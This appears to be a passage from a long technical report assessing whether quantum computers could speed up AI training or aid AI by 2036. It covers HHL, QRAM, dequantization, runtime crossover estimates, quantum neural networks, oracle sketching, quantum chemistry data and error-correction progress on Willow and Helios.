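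Running a trained network is no easier. Each new token depends on all the weights in use, and a quantum computer loading one gigabit per second would take 27 minutes to load 100 billion 16-bit weights, compared with 0.16 seconds for the A100. The simple rules between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are another difficulty. A quantum computer can apply any such rule if it keeps each number in its own qubits, but then it works through the network much as an ordinary computer does. To save steps, it has to pack the numbers into amplitudes, which quantum operations can only add together and multiply by fixed numbers, so applying the rule takes extra operations that may fail and need repeating.

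### Linear equations, quantum memory and a student's discovery

The most promising route to a larger speedup is an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009, known as HHL after their initials. It solves linear equations, and many methods in machine learning come down to these. A small example shows both its strength and its main weakness:

3x₁ + x₂ = 1

x₁ + 3x₂ = 0

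The numbers on the left form a matrix A with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and those on the right form a list b = (1, 0). There are two directions that A only stretches. It multiplies (1, 1) by 4 and (1, −1) by 2. These factors are called eigenvalues. Since b is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), the solution comes from dividing each part by its eigenvalue:

x = (1/8) × (1, 1) + (1/4) × (1, −1) = (3/8, −1/8)

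HHL does the same with amplitudes. It stores b as the amplitudes of a quantum state, splits the state into the directions that A only stretches, and writes each eigenvalue into some extra qubits. It then shrinks each part in proportion to its eigenvalue. A trillion unknowns fit into the amplitudes of only 40 qubits. As Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, set out, the running time of the original version grows as

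log(n) × s² × κ² / ε

where n is the number of equations and ε is the error allowed. The number of nonzero entries in each row is s, and κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest (in absolute value), which is 2 in the example. Ordinary methods take a time that grows at least in proportion to n, so for large n the saving can be exponential.

The saving requires the computer to turn b into a quantum state quickly, but if b is an arbitrary list of n numbers, just reading it takes n steps. The matrix must also have few nonzero entries per row and a small κ, and the computer needs a fast way to look up or calculate the matrix's entries. In a typical language model, nearly every entry of the weight matrices is nonzero.

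The answer is also hard to read out. In the example, HHL ends with the state (3|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√10. Measuring it gives 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise. A single measurement reveals little about x, and even many measurements of this kind would not reveal the minus sign. Each measurement also destroys the state, so the whole calculation must be repeated for the next one. Reading out all n numbers takes at least about n/ε² runs, which cancels the advantage. HHL is useful when someone needs only a summary of the solution, such as one average.

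Quantum random access memory, or QRAM, is meant to solve the loading problem. Ordinary memory takes one address and returns the number stored there. QRAM holding n numbers would take a superposition of addresses and return a superposition of the matching numbers in about log(n) steps. It would need working parts for each number, since any of them may be part of the superposition. Nobody has built one at a useful size. If the parts need error correction, a memory for a trillion numbers could take many trillions of physical qubits. An ordinary computer with a trillion processors would also be very fast, which could reduce QRAM's advantage.

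Even a perfect QRAM doesn't guarantee an advantage. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm that recommends products to customers exponentially faster than any ordinary method known then. Two years later Ewin Tang found an ordinary algorithm that matched it while trying to prove that none could.

Tang noticed that the quantum algorithm relied on a special way of storing the data, which also lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with large entries more likely to be picked. A table of customer preferences has low rank if a few tastes explain most of what customers like, and a modest random sample of such a table is enough to make good recommendations. Tang's algorithm was much slower in practice than the quantum one, but not exponentially slower. Researchers soon extended the method to other quantum algorithms for machine learning and called the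 process dequantization.

### The claim that training costs could collapse

Spiropulu and Neven suggest that a quantum computer with QRAM could one day reduce the number of steps in training from t × n² to n + t × log(n). Here n is the number of training examples, which they assume to be proportional to the number of weights, and t is the number of passes through the data. With a trillion examples and ten passes, the number of steps would fall from 10²⁵ to about 10¹², a factor of ten trillion. Nearly all the remaining steps would be spent loading the data into QRAM once. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a fast, error-corrected QRAM at a reasonable cost.

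The estimate comes from an algorithm that Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd (2021), in *A quantum algorithm for training wide and deep classical neural networks*, designed for a special kind of network. If the layers are extremely wide, there is a formula for what the network will predict, on average, after training:

prediction = k × K⁻¹ × y

The list y contains the correct answers for the training examples, each either +1 or −1. The matrix K contains the similarity between every pair of training examples, as measured by the network, and k contains the similarity between the new example and each training example. Computing K⁻¹ × y means solving n linear equations, the kind of problem HHL is designed for.

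HHL runs quickly here because the network is also very deep. In such a network, the similarity between two different examples becomes tiny compared with an example's similarity to itself. K is then almost a constant multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, so κ is close to 1. This also makes the problem easy for an ordinary computer.

In the simpler of the two versions that Zlokapa and colleagues describe, K drops out altogether, and the prediction is the sign of

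k₁y₁ + k₂y₂ + … + kₙyₙ

This is a vote in which each training example supports its own label, and similar examples count for more. An ordinary computer can estimate the result from a random sample of the examples. If c is the overlap between k and y, after scaling each list to length 1, the quantum computer needs about 1/c² measurements to find the sign, and the ordinary computer needs about 1/c² sampled examples.

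The other version keeps a few more entries in each row of K. Zlokapa and colleagues argue that results like Tang's don't apply to it, because K doesn't have low rank. But when a matrix is this close to the identity, inverting it takes only a small correction for each example in the sample, so sampling should work here too. An ordinary computer would then also need about n steps once to store the data, and little more than log(n) steps for each prediction. The claimed exponential advantage is over gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, which does far more work than this problem requires.

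The quantum algorithm also doesn't produce a trained network. It returns the sign of one prediction, and each further prediction needs another run. The tests ran on ordinary computers and involved telling apart pairs of handwritten digits. Language models get much of their ability from learning new internal features of their data during training, and the formula for very wide networks leaves this learning out. Even with a perfect QRAM, this algorithm is no reason to expect cheaper training for models like those of 2026.

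Spiropulu and Neven also expect quantum computers to reduce memory use and communication, for example with a recent method called quantum oracle sketching. These savings are separate from the claim about training time.

### The full cost of one training algorithm

*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a quantum algorithm for ordinary gradient descent. Its running time grows only as a power of log(n), where n is now the number of weights. The time is also proportional to the number of training steps, T, in the best case and to T² in a less favourable one.

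The difficulty is that HHL solves only linear equations, and the updates in training are not linear. The algorithm gets round this by treating products of weights as new variables. Suppose a network has a single weight u, and each training step replaces it with

0.9u + 0.1u²

If v stands for u², the rule becomes 0.9u + 0.1v, which is linear. But v also needs an update rule, and squaring the expression above gives

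0.81u² + 0.18u³ + 0.01u⁴

This requires new variables for u³ and u⁴, whose own rules need still higher powers, so the algorithm has to cut the list off at some power. With a million weights and products of up to three weights, there are about 10¹⁸ variables. That is too many for an ordinary computer to handle, but they fit into the amplitudes of 60 qubits. The algorithm then combines all the training steps into one huge set of linear equations and gives it to HHL.

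For this to work, most of the network's weights must be zero, each update must depend on only a few weights, and the errors from cutting off the list must shrink from step to step. Liu and colleagues tested the last condition on an ordinary computer. They trained an image-recognition network of 7 million weights in the usual way, kept the largest 10% of the weights and continued training. Their measure of the error fell at first but then grew exponentially. They therefore proposed reading the weights out of the quantum computer every 100 steps and loading them again, but doing this lowered the network's accuracy each time. For a network of 103 million weights, they checked only whether the early conditions looked suitable.

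In November 2026, Wolf and colleagues, most of them at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, calculated how many seconds this algorithm would take. They looked for the crossover point in three comparisons, each including more of the work than the last. The results below assume 100 training steps and only 100 nonzero weights, however large the network is.

| What the comparison includes | Ordinary method | Weights at crossover | Time at crossover |
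|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the linear equations | Solving the same equations | 10³ | 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years |
| Loading and readout as well | Solving the same equations | 10⁶ | 10¹⁹ seconds, or over 20 times the age of the universe |
| The whole training pipeline | Usual gradient descent | About 10²¹ | Over 10²⁰ seconds, or over 200 times the age of the universe |

The first crossover looks achievable, but nobody would train a network by solving these equations on an ordinary computer. With 1,000 weights, the equations contain about 10⁹ variables for every training step. The same slow processor would finish the 100 steps in about three minutes using gradient descent, according to the formula that Wolf and colleagues use for that method.

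Readout accounts for the jump to 10¹⁹ seconds. The number of runs it needs grows with the cube of the number of nonzero weights:

100³ / 0.01² = 10¹⁰ runs

where 0.01 is the error allowed. The time for each run also grows with the square of the number of nonzero weights, so the total grows with its fifth power. To keep the advantage as networks get larger, the number of nonzero weights must grow more slowly than the fifth root of the network's size. For a network of a trillion weights, the fifth root is about 250. If a tenth of the weights are nonzero, as in the tests by Liu and colleagues, the quantum computer never catches up once readout is included.

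In the third comparison, an ordinary computer also has to calculate how the error depends on every weight before the quantum computer can start, and this takes as long as one step of gradient descent. The quantum computer then replaces the other 99 steps. It can therefore be at most about 100 times as fast, however large the network is, which rules out an exponential speedup.

Many of the assumptions favor the quantum computer. It performs a logical operation every 10 nanoseconds, a thousand times as fast as Hoefler's machine, and gets the special states that error correction needs without counting the resources needed to make them. The estimate also leaves out failed runs, assumes that errors shrink during training, and has the quantum computer return only 100 weights, while gradient descent returns all of them. The ordinary processor does only 10⁹ operations per second, about one two-millionth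 of the rated speed of a single B200. With a B200 instead, the crossover would move to around 10²⁷ weights.

Other assumptions in the study put the quantum computer at a disadvantage. It works on one run at a time, although several machines could share the runs. The study also uses an older solver, because nobody has published a full resource estimate for the more efficient one that Liu and colleagues had in mind. The older solver's time grows with κ²/ε², and the newer one's roughly with κ × log(1/ε). For the study's values, κ = 202 and ε = 0.01, these differ by a factor of about 400,000. If the two solvers are otherwise equally fast, the final crossover would fall to around 10¹⁵ weights and ten million years. The corrections in both directions are enormous, but none comes close to making the algorithm practical for networks of today's size.

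### Quantum circuits as neural networks

Another approach is to replace part or all of the neural network with a quantum circuit. The circuit contains operations with adjustable angles, which act as weights. Other operations encode the input, and the output is the average of many measurements. An ordinary computer then adjusts the angles to reduce the error, as in normal training. Such circuits run on small, noisy quantum computers, so researchers have been able to experiment with them for years.

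Quantum neural networks, which are quantum circuits with adjustable angles, are hard to train. In 2018 Jarrod McClean, Hartmut Neven and colleagues at Google showed that, in circuits with random angles, the slope used to adjust each angle shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. With 50 qubits, a typical slope is around 2⁻²⁵, or 3 × 10⁻⁸. Distinguishing such a slope from zero takes about 2⁵⁰ measurements, or 10¹⁵. At a million measurements per second, that would take more than 30 years for a single angle.

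Even when the slopes are large enough to measure, finding them takes less work in an ordinary network. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the network's weights and takes only about twice as much computing as running the network forwards. The standard method for quantum circuits requires measuring the output at two settings of each angle, so a circuit with a billion angles would need two billion sets of measurements for every update.

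Researchers can avoid the vanishing slopes by restricting the circuit, for example by making it shallow or starting from carefully chosen angles. But Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the restrictions that provably keep the slopes large also make the circuit easy for an ordinary computer to simulate. Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues explain when this happens in *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* (2025). An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate one group of quantum operations, called Clifford operations, even on many qubits. A circuit becomes hard to simulate only when it contains enough operations of other kinds. With m of these, the computing time for one standard simulation method grows as 4ᵐ, a factor of about a million for ten operations and 10³⁰ for fifty.

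Some circuits can only produce functions that have a fairly simple formula. Working out which formula a given set of angles produces may be very hard, but a developer can train the formula directly on an ordinary computer, without running or simulating the circuit. Masot-Llima and colleagues find that circuits outside both groups remain candidates for a quantum advantage, but don't claim one for any practical task.

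Making the circuits larger doesn't necessarily help. Melchor Hernandez, Pastorello and De Palma (2025), in *Efficient classical computation of the neural tangent kernel of quantum neural networks*, studied a broad class of very wide quantum networks. As with very wide ordinary networks, a formula gives the result of training. The formula includes an average over all possible starting angles, but they proved that averaging over just four values of each angle gives exactly the same result. At those four values, every operation is a Clifford operation, so an ordinary computer can efficiently predict what the trained network will do. These networks therefore offer no quantum advantage.

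Some companies have put such circuits inside language models. In 2025 IonQ, which builds quantum computers, added one to a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. It reported accuracy up to 3.14% higher than with ordinary networks of similar size, in tests that included simulated circuits. In the same year a Chinese team used the 72-qubit Origin Wukong computer to help adapt a language model with a billion weights to new tasks. In both cases ordinary chips still did nearly all the arithmetic. A small circuit may prove useful, but if an ordinary computer can simulate it, the model doesn't need a quantum computer.

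### What kind of algorithm would change this

These results all concern known algorithms. A better one could change the conclusions, but it would need to offer much more than a quadratic speedup. The hypothetical quantum computer described by Hoefler and colleagues does about 10¹⁰ operations in two weeks, while the largest training run possible in 2026 takes about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A quantum algorithm that needed only the square root of that number of operations would still need several thousand times more than the machine could do in two weeks. An algorithm that needed only the cube root would take about a billion operations and finish within two days.

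The algorithm would also have to avoid the problems that cancel HHL's speedup. One way would be to find a short rule that generates the numbers a training step needs, so that the computer doesn't have to load them or calculate a slope for every weight first. That seems more likely for a new type of network designed around such a rule than for the language models of 2026. The result would have to be small, or the quantum computer would have to be able to keep using it without measuring it. The method must also work when most weights are nonzero, and it must stay faster than classical methods based on random sampling, such as Tang's.

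A convincing result would be a resource estimate as complete as that of Wolf and colleagues, but comparing a quantum computer with modern AI chips. It would have to show that the quantum computer would finish within months, and before the chips, for a network of a trillion weights that performs as well as the best ordinary model.

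## What quantum computers could give AI other than speed

A quantum computer that trains networks no faster than an ordinary chip could still help AI if it needed far less memory, or if it produced data that ordinary computers can't. The best evidence that it could save memory is a theorem from April 2026, which is also the strongest recent result in favour of quantum AI. The argument that it could supply new data is older and starts from the fact that molecules and materials obey quantum physics.

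### Learning from data without storing it

Most quantum algorithms for machine learning need their data in superposition, which raises the problem of loading it. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does without QRAM, called quantum oracle sketching. It reads examples one at a time, uses each to turn the quantum state slightly, and then discards the example. The team includes Hartmut Neven and others at Google, and two members also work for Oratomic, a quantum-computing company.

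The search among 00, 01, 10 and 11 shows how this works. That search relied on a circuit that reversed the sign of the amplitude of 10, the right answer. Suppose nobody has such a circuit, only a stream of random examples, each of which gives one string and says whether it is right. An amplitude can be pictured as an arrow, and reversing its sign means turning the arrow by 180 degrees. In 400 examples, each string should appear about 100 times. Whenever the example is 10, the computer turns the arrow for 10 by 1.8 degrees, and it does nothing for the other strings. By the end the arrow has turned by about

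100 × 1.8 = 180 degrees

and the computer has not kept a single example. With N strings and M examples, each turn is 180 × N/M degrees.

Chance makes the total slightly wrong. If 10 appears only 91 times, the arrow stops 16 degrees short. More examples reduce the error, and an error of ε takes about N/ε of them. An algorithm that uses the operation Q times needs fresh examples each time, and each use must be Q times as accurate, so the total is about

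M = Q × N/(ε/Q) = N × Q²/ε

Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can work with fundamentally fewer examples. Sketching is useless for some algorithms because the number of examples grows with the square of the number of times the algorithm uses the operation. Grover's search uses the operation about √N times and would need about N² examples, while an ordinary computer would find the right answer after about N.

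Algorithms for linear equations can need far fewer uses, and the team extended sketching to the lists and tables of numbers that these algorithms work on. Suppose a company wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative ones. It turns each review into a list x of D numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, most of them zero. A linear classifier gives every word a weight and predicts

label = sign of (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D)

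The standard choice of weights is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X is the table of all the reviews, Xᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, y lists the correct labels (+1 or −1), I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number that stops the weights from growing too large. Finding w means solving linear equations. An ordinary program that learns as the reviews arrive usually keeps all D weights in memory. A quantum computer can hold them as amplitudes, and for 100,000 words that takes 17 qubits, plus some for the calculation.

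To extract useful information from this state, the quantum computer prepares it many times and applies a random operation before each measurement. An ordinary computer records the results, which physicists call a classical shadow of the state. Zhao and colleagues also make the state interfere with a known one so that the records preserve the signs of the weights. An ordinary computer can then use these records to estimate the weighted sum for any new review that contains few words. The company now has a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, and it no longer needs the quantum computer.

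### What the theorem says

For N examples with D features each, such as words, the classification theorem compares two machines that see the same number of examples, about N apart from logarithmic factors:

quantum computer: succeeds with size poly(log D)

ordinary computer: fails with size D^0.99

Here poly(log D) means some fixed power of log D, and 0.99 could be any number below one. With a million features, D^0.99 is about 870,000, so an ordinary machine needs nearly as much memory as there are features. With less memory, it does hardly better than guessing. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so it describes how the sizes grow but doesn't give an exact size for any particular D. It also assumes that each review has few words, that each word occurs in few reviews, that small errors in the data don't change the weights much, and that the new review is not a borderline case.

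The ordinary computer fails because it forgets. In the hardest cases, each useful fact is scattered over a block of about N noisy examples, and the machine has to remember its part of the fact until the next block. With S bits of memory it can carry at most S bits from one block to the next, or S × M/N bits over M examples. If the task requires K bits, then

S × M/N ≥ K

Substituting the quantum computer's M = N × Q² (for a fixed error) gives S ≥ K/Q². For a quadratic speedup, K is about Q², so S need only be about one bit of memory. A large memory advantage therefore requires a problem on which the quantum computer needs far fewer than √K looks. Zhao and colleagues use a problem where Q stays constant while K grows almost in proportion to N.

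This is a firmer result than the speedups that Tang and others dequantized, because it covers every possible ordinary algorithm, including those not yet invented, and holds even if the ordinary computer has unlimited time. But the proof that ordinary machines fail uses specially constructed data. An ordinary machine with too little memory will fail on that data but may still do well on real film reviews.

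The theorem also doesn't remove the limit on how much stored data can be read back from qubits. *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains that n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes but can return only about n bits of stored information, a limit known as Holevo's bound. Quantum states can replace exponentially many bits only for certain questions about the data, such as which of two families a very long list belongs to. Sixty qubits therefore could not store a language model's weights for a chip to read back.

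### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory saving on real data, including IMDb film reviews and records of gene activity in 68,000 blood cells. One task was to tell two categories apart, such as positive and negative reviews or two types of cell. The other was to find the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits for each task. Zhao and colleagues report that it used about a million times less memory than methods that store the whole data set, and about 10,000 times less than streaming methods, which, like the quantum method, discard each example after use.

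For classification, they calculate the number of qubits as

2 × log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 4

with each logarithm rounded up. The number s is the most nonzero entries in any row or column of the table. Take an invented collection of 50,000 reviews and 100,000 words, in which the commonest word occurs in 30,000 reviews. It needs 36 + 15 + 4 = 55 qubits. If the reviews, the vocabulary and the use of the commonest word all double, it needs 58.

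The researchers did not run these tasks on a quantum computer, and the full circuits were too large to simulate on an ordinary one. The theory guarantees that the method reaches the exact solution given enough examples, so they calculated that solution directly and took the number of qubits from the formula. They simulated only the sketching step, on much smaller problems, where it needed about as many examples as they had predicted. In the tests, they also predicted one review or cell at a time and left out the readout that would produce a reusable model.

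The saving looks more valuable than it is because Zhao and colleagues compare logical qubits with stored numbers. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each, or about a thousandth of the memory on one B200. In their appendix, they say the streaming methods need more than 10,000 numbers for both data sets, which by itself guarantees a factor of only about 170. Each logical qubit also takes many physical ones, so ordinary memory is far cheaper at this scale.

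The method may also need an enormous number of examples. Apart from logarithmic factors, the guarantee for classification is

N × s⁷ × κ⁴ / (γ⁴ × δ)

where κ measures how sensitive the equations are to errors, γ is the new review's distance from the boundary between positive and negative, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Even if no word occurred in more than 100 of 50,000 reviews, with κ = 10 and both γ and δ at 0.1, this comes to 5 × 10²⁷ examples. At a billion examples per second, that would take 160 billion years. The researchers say that such bounds are probably much too pessimistic for real data, but they have no better figure and left the number of examples out of their comparison.

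They do not claim to save time over an ordinary computer with enough memory. That computer's running time grows at about the same rate, and its individual operations are faster.

Two newsletter writers noted similar limits. amithagar describes the result as a compression of memory, and GTTP notes that sketching has yet to beat practical methods tuned to a particular kind of data, or to show an advantage on real hardware. Later research has extended the theory more than the practical case. *Quantum Computing for Network Security Classification* (2026), for instance, compared memory estimates on computer-security data and found that sketching did well against storing everything but did not always beat streaming, which needs very little memory once it drops rare features.

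*The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) proves a similar memory gap for drawing random samples from the solution of N linear equations. The quantum method uses about log N qubits and N³ × (log N)² examples, while an ordinary computer given the same number of examples needs at least about N/(log N)² bits. Ignoring constant factors, a million equations would take 4 × 10²⁰ examples, and the guaranteed saving would be only about 2,500 bits.

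*Four Ways to Stream* (2026) points out that sketching assumes the examples in the data stream are independent and needs more of them when they are correlated. If the same information arrives ten times, the method needs ten times as many examples. *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026) adds that the method depends on a working link between the stream and the quantum computer.

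The best use would be processing a data stream too large to store. In Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, lead author Haimeng Zhao gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data an hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. But one petabyte an hour is about 2,200 gigabits per second, and the future quantum computer that Hoefler and colleagues imagined would take in only one gigabit per second. Many sketching operations can run in any order, so a better design might run them in parallel, but nobody has worked out how fast it would be.

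Zhao also writes that 300 logical qubits could outperform an ordinary machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but only with a data set and a running time on the same scale. He says the results do not yet imply any immediate use for large language models. The theorems cover linear equations, linear classifiers and principal components, while a language model passes data through many layers with nonlinear rules between them. If sketching becomes practical by 2036, it is more likely to help a few sciences with huge streams of data than to improve AI's general abilities.

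### Quantum computers as a source of training data

A neural network can learn chemistry from a table of molecules and their properties, but someone must first measure or calculate those properties. Laboratory measurements are slow, and exact calculations quickly become impossible as molecules get larger. Chemists describe a molecule by the places its electrons can occupy, called spin orbitals. Each spin orbital can be full or empty, so 100 of them allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations, and the electrons can be in a superposition of these combinations.

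A quantum computer can represent each spin orbital with one qubit, using 1 for full and 0 for empty. The program prepares a state close to the molecule's lowest-energy state and applies operations that imitate the forces on the electrons. The arrows for the amplitudes then turn at a rate proportional to the energy, which the computer can measure. Repeating this for many arrangements of atoms produces a table of structures and energies. An ordinary network trained on the table can predict the energy of a new arrangement in a fraction of a second, and chemists can use these predictions to work out which structures are stable and how fast they react.

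In their review *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, Google researchers Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) cite proofs that data from a quantum computer can let an ordinary model do things that no ordinary computation could do alone, because the data contains answers that an ordinary computer could not have worked out in a reasonable time. They also warn that it has been hard to turn theoretical advantages into practical ones, though they count quantum simulation among the few applications that researchers have worked out in detail.

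Quantum computers would produce little training data at first. In 2021 Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated that one energy calculation for FeMoco, a cluster of metal atoms that helps bacteria make fertiliser from air, would take about four days on a machine with four million physical qubits. At that speed, one computer would produce about 90 results a year. Newer methods need fewer resources, but Meta's Open Molecules data set, released in 2025, already contains over 100 million approximate calculations. Developers would probably train a network on the approximate results, then correct it with a few hundred quantum ones.

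Google has tried a small version of this idea on its Willow chip. *Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes* (2025) combined the chip with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), in which atomic nuclei act as tiny magnets. Their influence on one another falls with the cube of the distance, so ordinary NMR has trouble measuring atoms that are far apart. In the experiment, the researchers let the nuclei interact for a while, disturbed some of them, reversed the interaction and measured how much of the original signal returned. This echo depends on how far the disturbance has spread, and so on the positions of the atoms.

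To infer the structure from the echo, researchers guess a structure, calculate its echo, compare that with the measurement and adjust the guess. The calculation generally becomes exponentially harder for an ordinary computer as the number of nuclei grows. Willow did this calculation for two molecules, with 15 and 28 atoms, and the team used the results to correct its model of how the molecules move. The calculation needed at most 15 qubits. An ordinary computer can easily store the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 amplitudes, so the experiment tested the procedure without going beyond what ordinary machines can do. The 13,000-fold speedup that Google claimed at the same time came from an artificial problem on 65 qubits.

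If this works for larger molecules, it could extend AI's lead over people in a scientific speciality. It might also allow reinforcement learning where no other automatic check exists, because a quantum computer could score the molecules a model proposes. At four days per score, though, the training would be very slow. Neither use would teach a model to choose a research direction or understand what a customer wants.

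### Learning from quantum states directly

Some data are quantum, such as the quantum state produced by a sensor or a sample of material. Measuring the state turns it into ordinary data and destroys most of what it contained. A qubit has three basic properties, X, Y and Z, and measuring one disturbs the other two. But with two identical copies, a quantum computer can measure the products XX, YY and ZZ together. If X averages 0.6 on one copy, XX averages 0.6² = 0.36, so the result gives the size of X's average but not its sign.

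For n qubits there are 4ⁿ such properties. If a computer can hold two copies of the quantum state at once, the number of copies it needs to estimate the sizes of all these properties grows in proportion to n. If it has to measure each copy separately, the number grows as 2ⁿ, about a million for 20 qubits. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues demonstrated this advantage in *Science* in 2022, using up to 40 qubits of a Google processor to hold two copies of a 20-qubit state. Ordinary computing can't make up for the difference, because the separate measurements never collect the missing information.

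The states in that test came from the processor, not from a natural sample. IQIM's *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform* (2025) describes a later experiment that used light. Physicists linked light beams at the quantum level to learn the pattern of disturbances in an optical device. The Technical University of Denmark announced that this had cut the time from 20 million years to 15 minutes. The 20 million years is an estimate for the same task without the quantum link, so it doesn't measure the speed of ordinary AI. The method could become valuable for quantum sensors and for studying unusual materials, but it doesn't help with text, photographs or computer code, which are already ordinary data.

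### Whether ordinary methods are good enough

Chemists already have good approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the overall density of the electrons instead of every combination of their positions, and its computing time usually grows with about the cube of the molecule's size. Machine learning is now improving this method. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a network called Skala on accurate calculations for small molecules, all done on ordinary computers, and reported errors small enough for many chemical predictions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned mainly from laboratory measurements of about 170,000 structures and needed no quantum simulation.

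The quantum advantage may also be smaller than it looks. A quantum computer can efficiently find a molecule's lowest energy only if it starts from a state close to the one with that energy. If a classical method can supply such a state, it can often estimate the energy well too. In 2023 Seunghoon Lee, Garnet Chan and colleagues examined a range of molecules and materials and concluded that nobody had yet found evidence of an exponential advantage across chemistry. They did not rule out smaller speedups.

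The case for quantum computers is stronger for problems where electrons influence one another so much that the usual approximations fail, as in some magnets and superconductors, and for simulating how a quantum system changes over time. Those problems matter, but they are only part of chemistry. Ordinary methods will also keep improving, so fewer problems may need a quantum computer by the time one is ready.

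### From a new material to a new chip

Quantum simulation could indirectly improve AI's general abilities if it led to better materials for ordinary chips. Engineers want wires with less resistance, insulators that leak less, and transistors that switch at a lower voltage. A better material for any of these would save energy in every calculation, so data centres could do more computing with the same electricity. AI would benefit just as it would from any other improvement in chips.

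Finding candidate materials is often easier than testing them and making them work in chips. In 2023 Google DeepMind used a neural network and density functional theory to predict about 380,000 stable new crystals, far more than laboratories can test. A chip material must also form even layers a few atoms thick across a 300 mm wafer, survive the heat of later manufacturing steps, and work for years beside the chip's other materials. Researchers can predict little of this by simulating a perfect crystal.

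New chip materials have taken a decade or more to get from research into products. By the early 2000s, the insulating layer in transistors was only about five atoms thick and leaked badly. Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based replacement in 2007, roughly ten years after researchers started serious work on it. IBM announced chips with copper wiring in 1997, after more than a decade of research. Researchers in Switzerland made a transistor from a single layer of molybdenum disulphide in 2011, and fifteen years later no leading AI chip uses one.

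If a quantum computer identified a suitable material by the start of 2027, and the material took as long as hafnium to reach production, it would be in production around 2037. AI could shorten the search and help plan the experiments, but factories would still have to test the material, buy equipment and learn to make chips with few defects. Chips based on a quantum computer's discovery are therefore unlikely to affect the capability gap by the end of 2036.

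## When quantum computers could matter, and when the gap may close

Quantum computers can affect AI by 2036 only if someone builds a large, reliable one in time. Error correction has improved a lot since 2024, but the machines are still small.

### What one reliable qubit costs

The best-studied way to correct errors is the surface code, which spreads one logical qubit over a square grid of physical qubits. Some of these hold the data, and the others check them for errors. The size of the grid is called its distance, d. A surface code uses

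d² data qubits + (d² − 1) check qubits = 2d² − 1 physical qubits

and can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors at once. The logical qubit fails only when at least (d + 1)/2 errors strike together in the wrong places. If p is the error rate of the physical qubits and p* is the threshold, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(p/p*)^((d + 1)/2)

Raising d by two means it takes one more physical error to cause a logical error, which divides the logical error rate by p*/p. Engineers call this factor Λ (lambda). At the threshold, Λ is 1 and a larger code brings no benefit.

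Google's researchers reported in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) that a distance-7 code on their Willow chip made 1,430 uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checks, with a Λ of 2.14. At the same Λ, a distance-9 code would make about 670. Distance 27 is ten steps up from distance 7, so it would make

1,430 / 2.14¹⁰ ≈ 0.7 errors per million rounds

One logical qubit of that quality would take 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits, almost fourteen times as many as Willow has.

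Reducing the error rate of physical qubits helps more than adding qubits. Halving that error rate, p, doubles Λ. At distance 27, the logical error rate is proportional to 1/Λ¹⁴, so it would fall by a factor of 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, with no additional qubits.

### Helios and Willow

Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers from electrically charged atoms, set the current error-correction record in October 2026. Its Helios machine holds 98 barium ions and can bring any two together, whereas Willow's qubits are fixed circuits that interact only with their neighbours. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, tested a related design called the color code. One logical qubit made about 550 errors per million rounds when built from 13 physical qubits, 38 when built from 37, and 5 when built from 73. Willow's best result is 772 errors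 per million rounds, reported in *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025).

The table extends the 2024 Willow result and the Helios result to lower error rates, assuming Λ stays the same as the codes grow.

| | Willow, 2024 | Helios, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per million rounds at distance 7 | 1,430 | 5 |
| Λ | 2.14 | 12 |
| Physical qubits for one error in a million rounds | 1,457 | 121 |
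| Physical qubits for one error in 10 billion rounds | 5,201 | 433 |
| Time per round | 1.1 microseconds | Milliseconds |

The Helios figure is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each. Lavasani and colleagues give a range of 3 to 9 errors per million, which is only a 68% interval. Their 580,000 rounds are also too few to reveal rare problems. Google ran a simpler code for 20 billion rounds and found that the error rate stopped falling at about one in 10 billion. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit roughly 30 neighbouring qubits, and the researchers did not know why. Nobody has yet run an ion machine long enough to tell whether it has a similar problem.

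Helios is also much slower than Willow, which completes a million rounds in about a second. A trapped-ion machine that takes 1 to 5 milliseconds per round would need 17 to 83 minutes. A calculation with billions of steps would take hours at Willow's speed and months or years on the trapped-ion machine.

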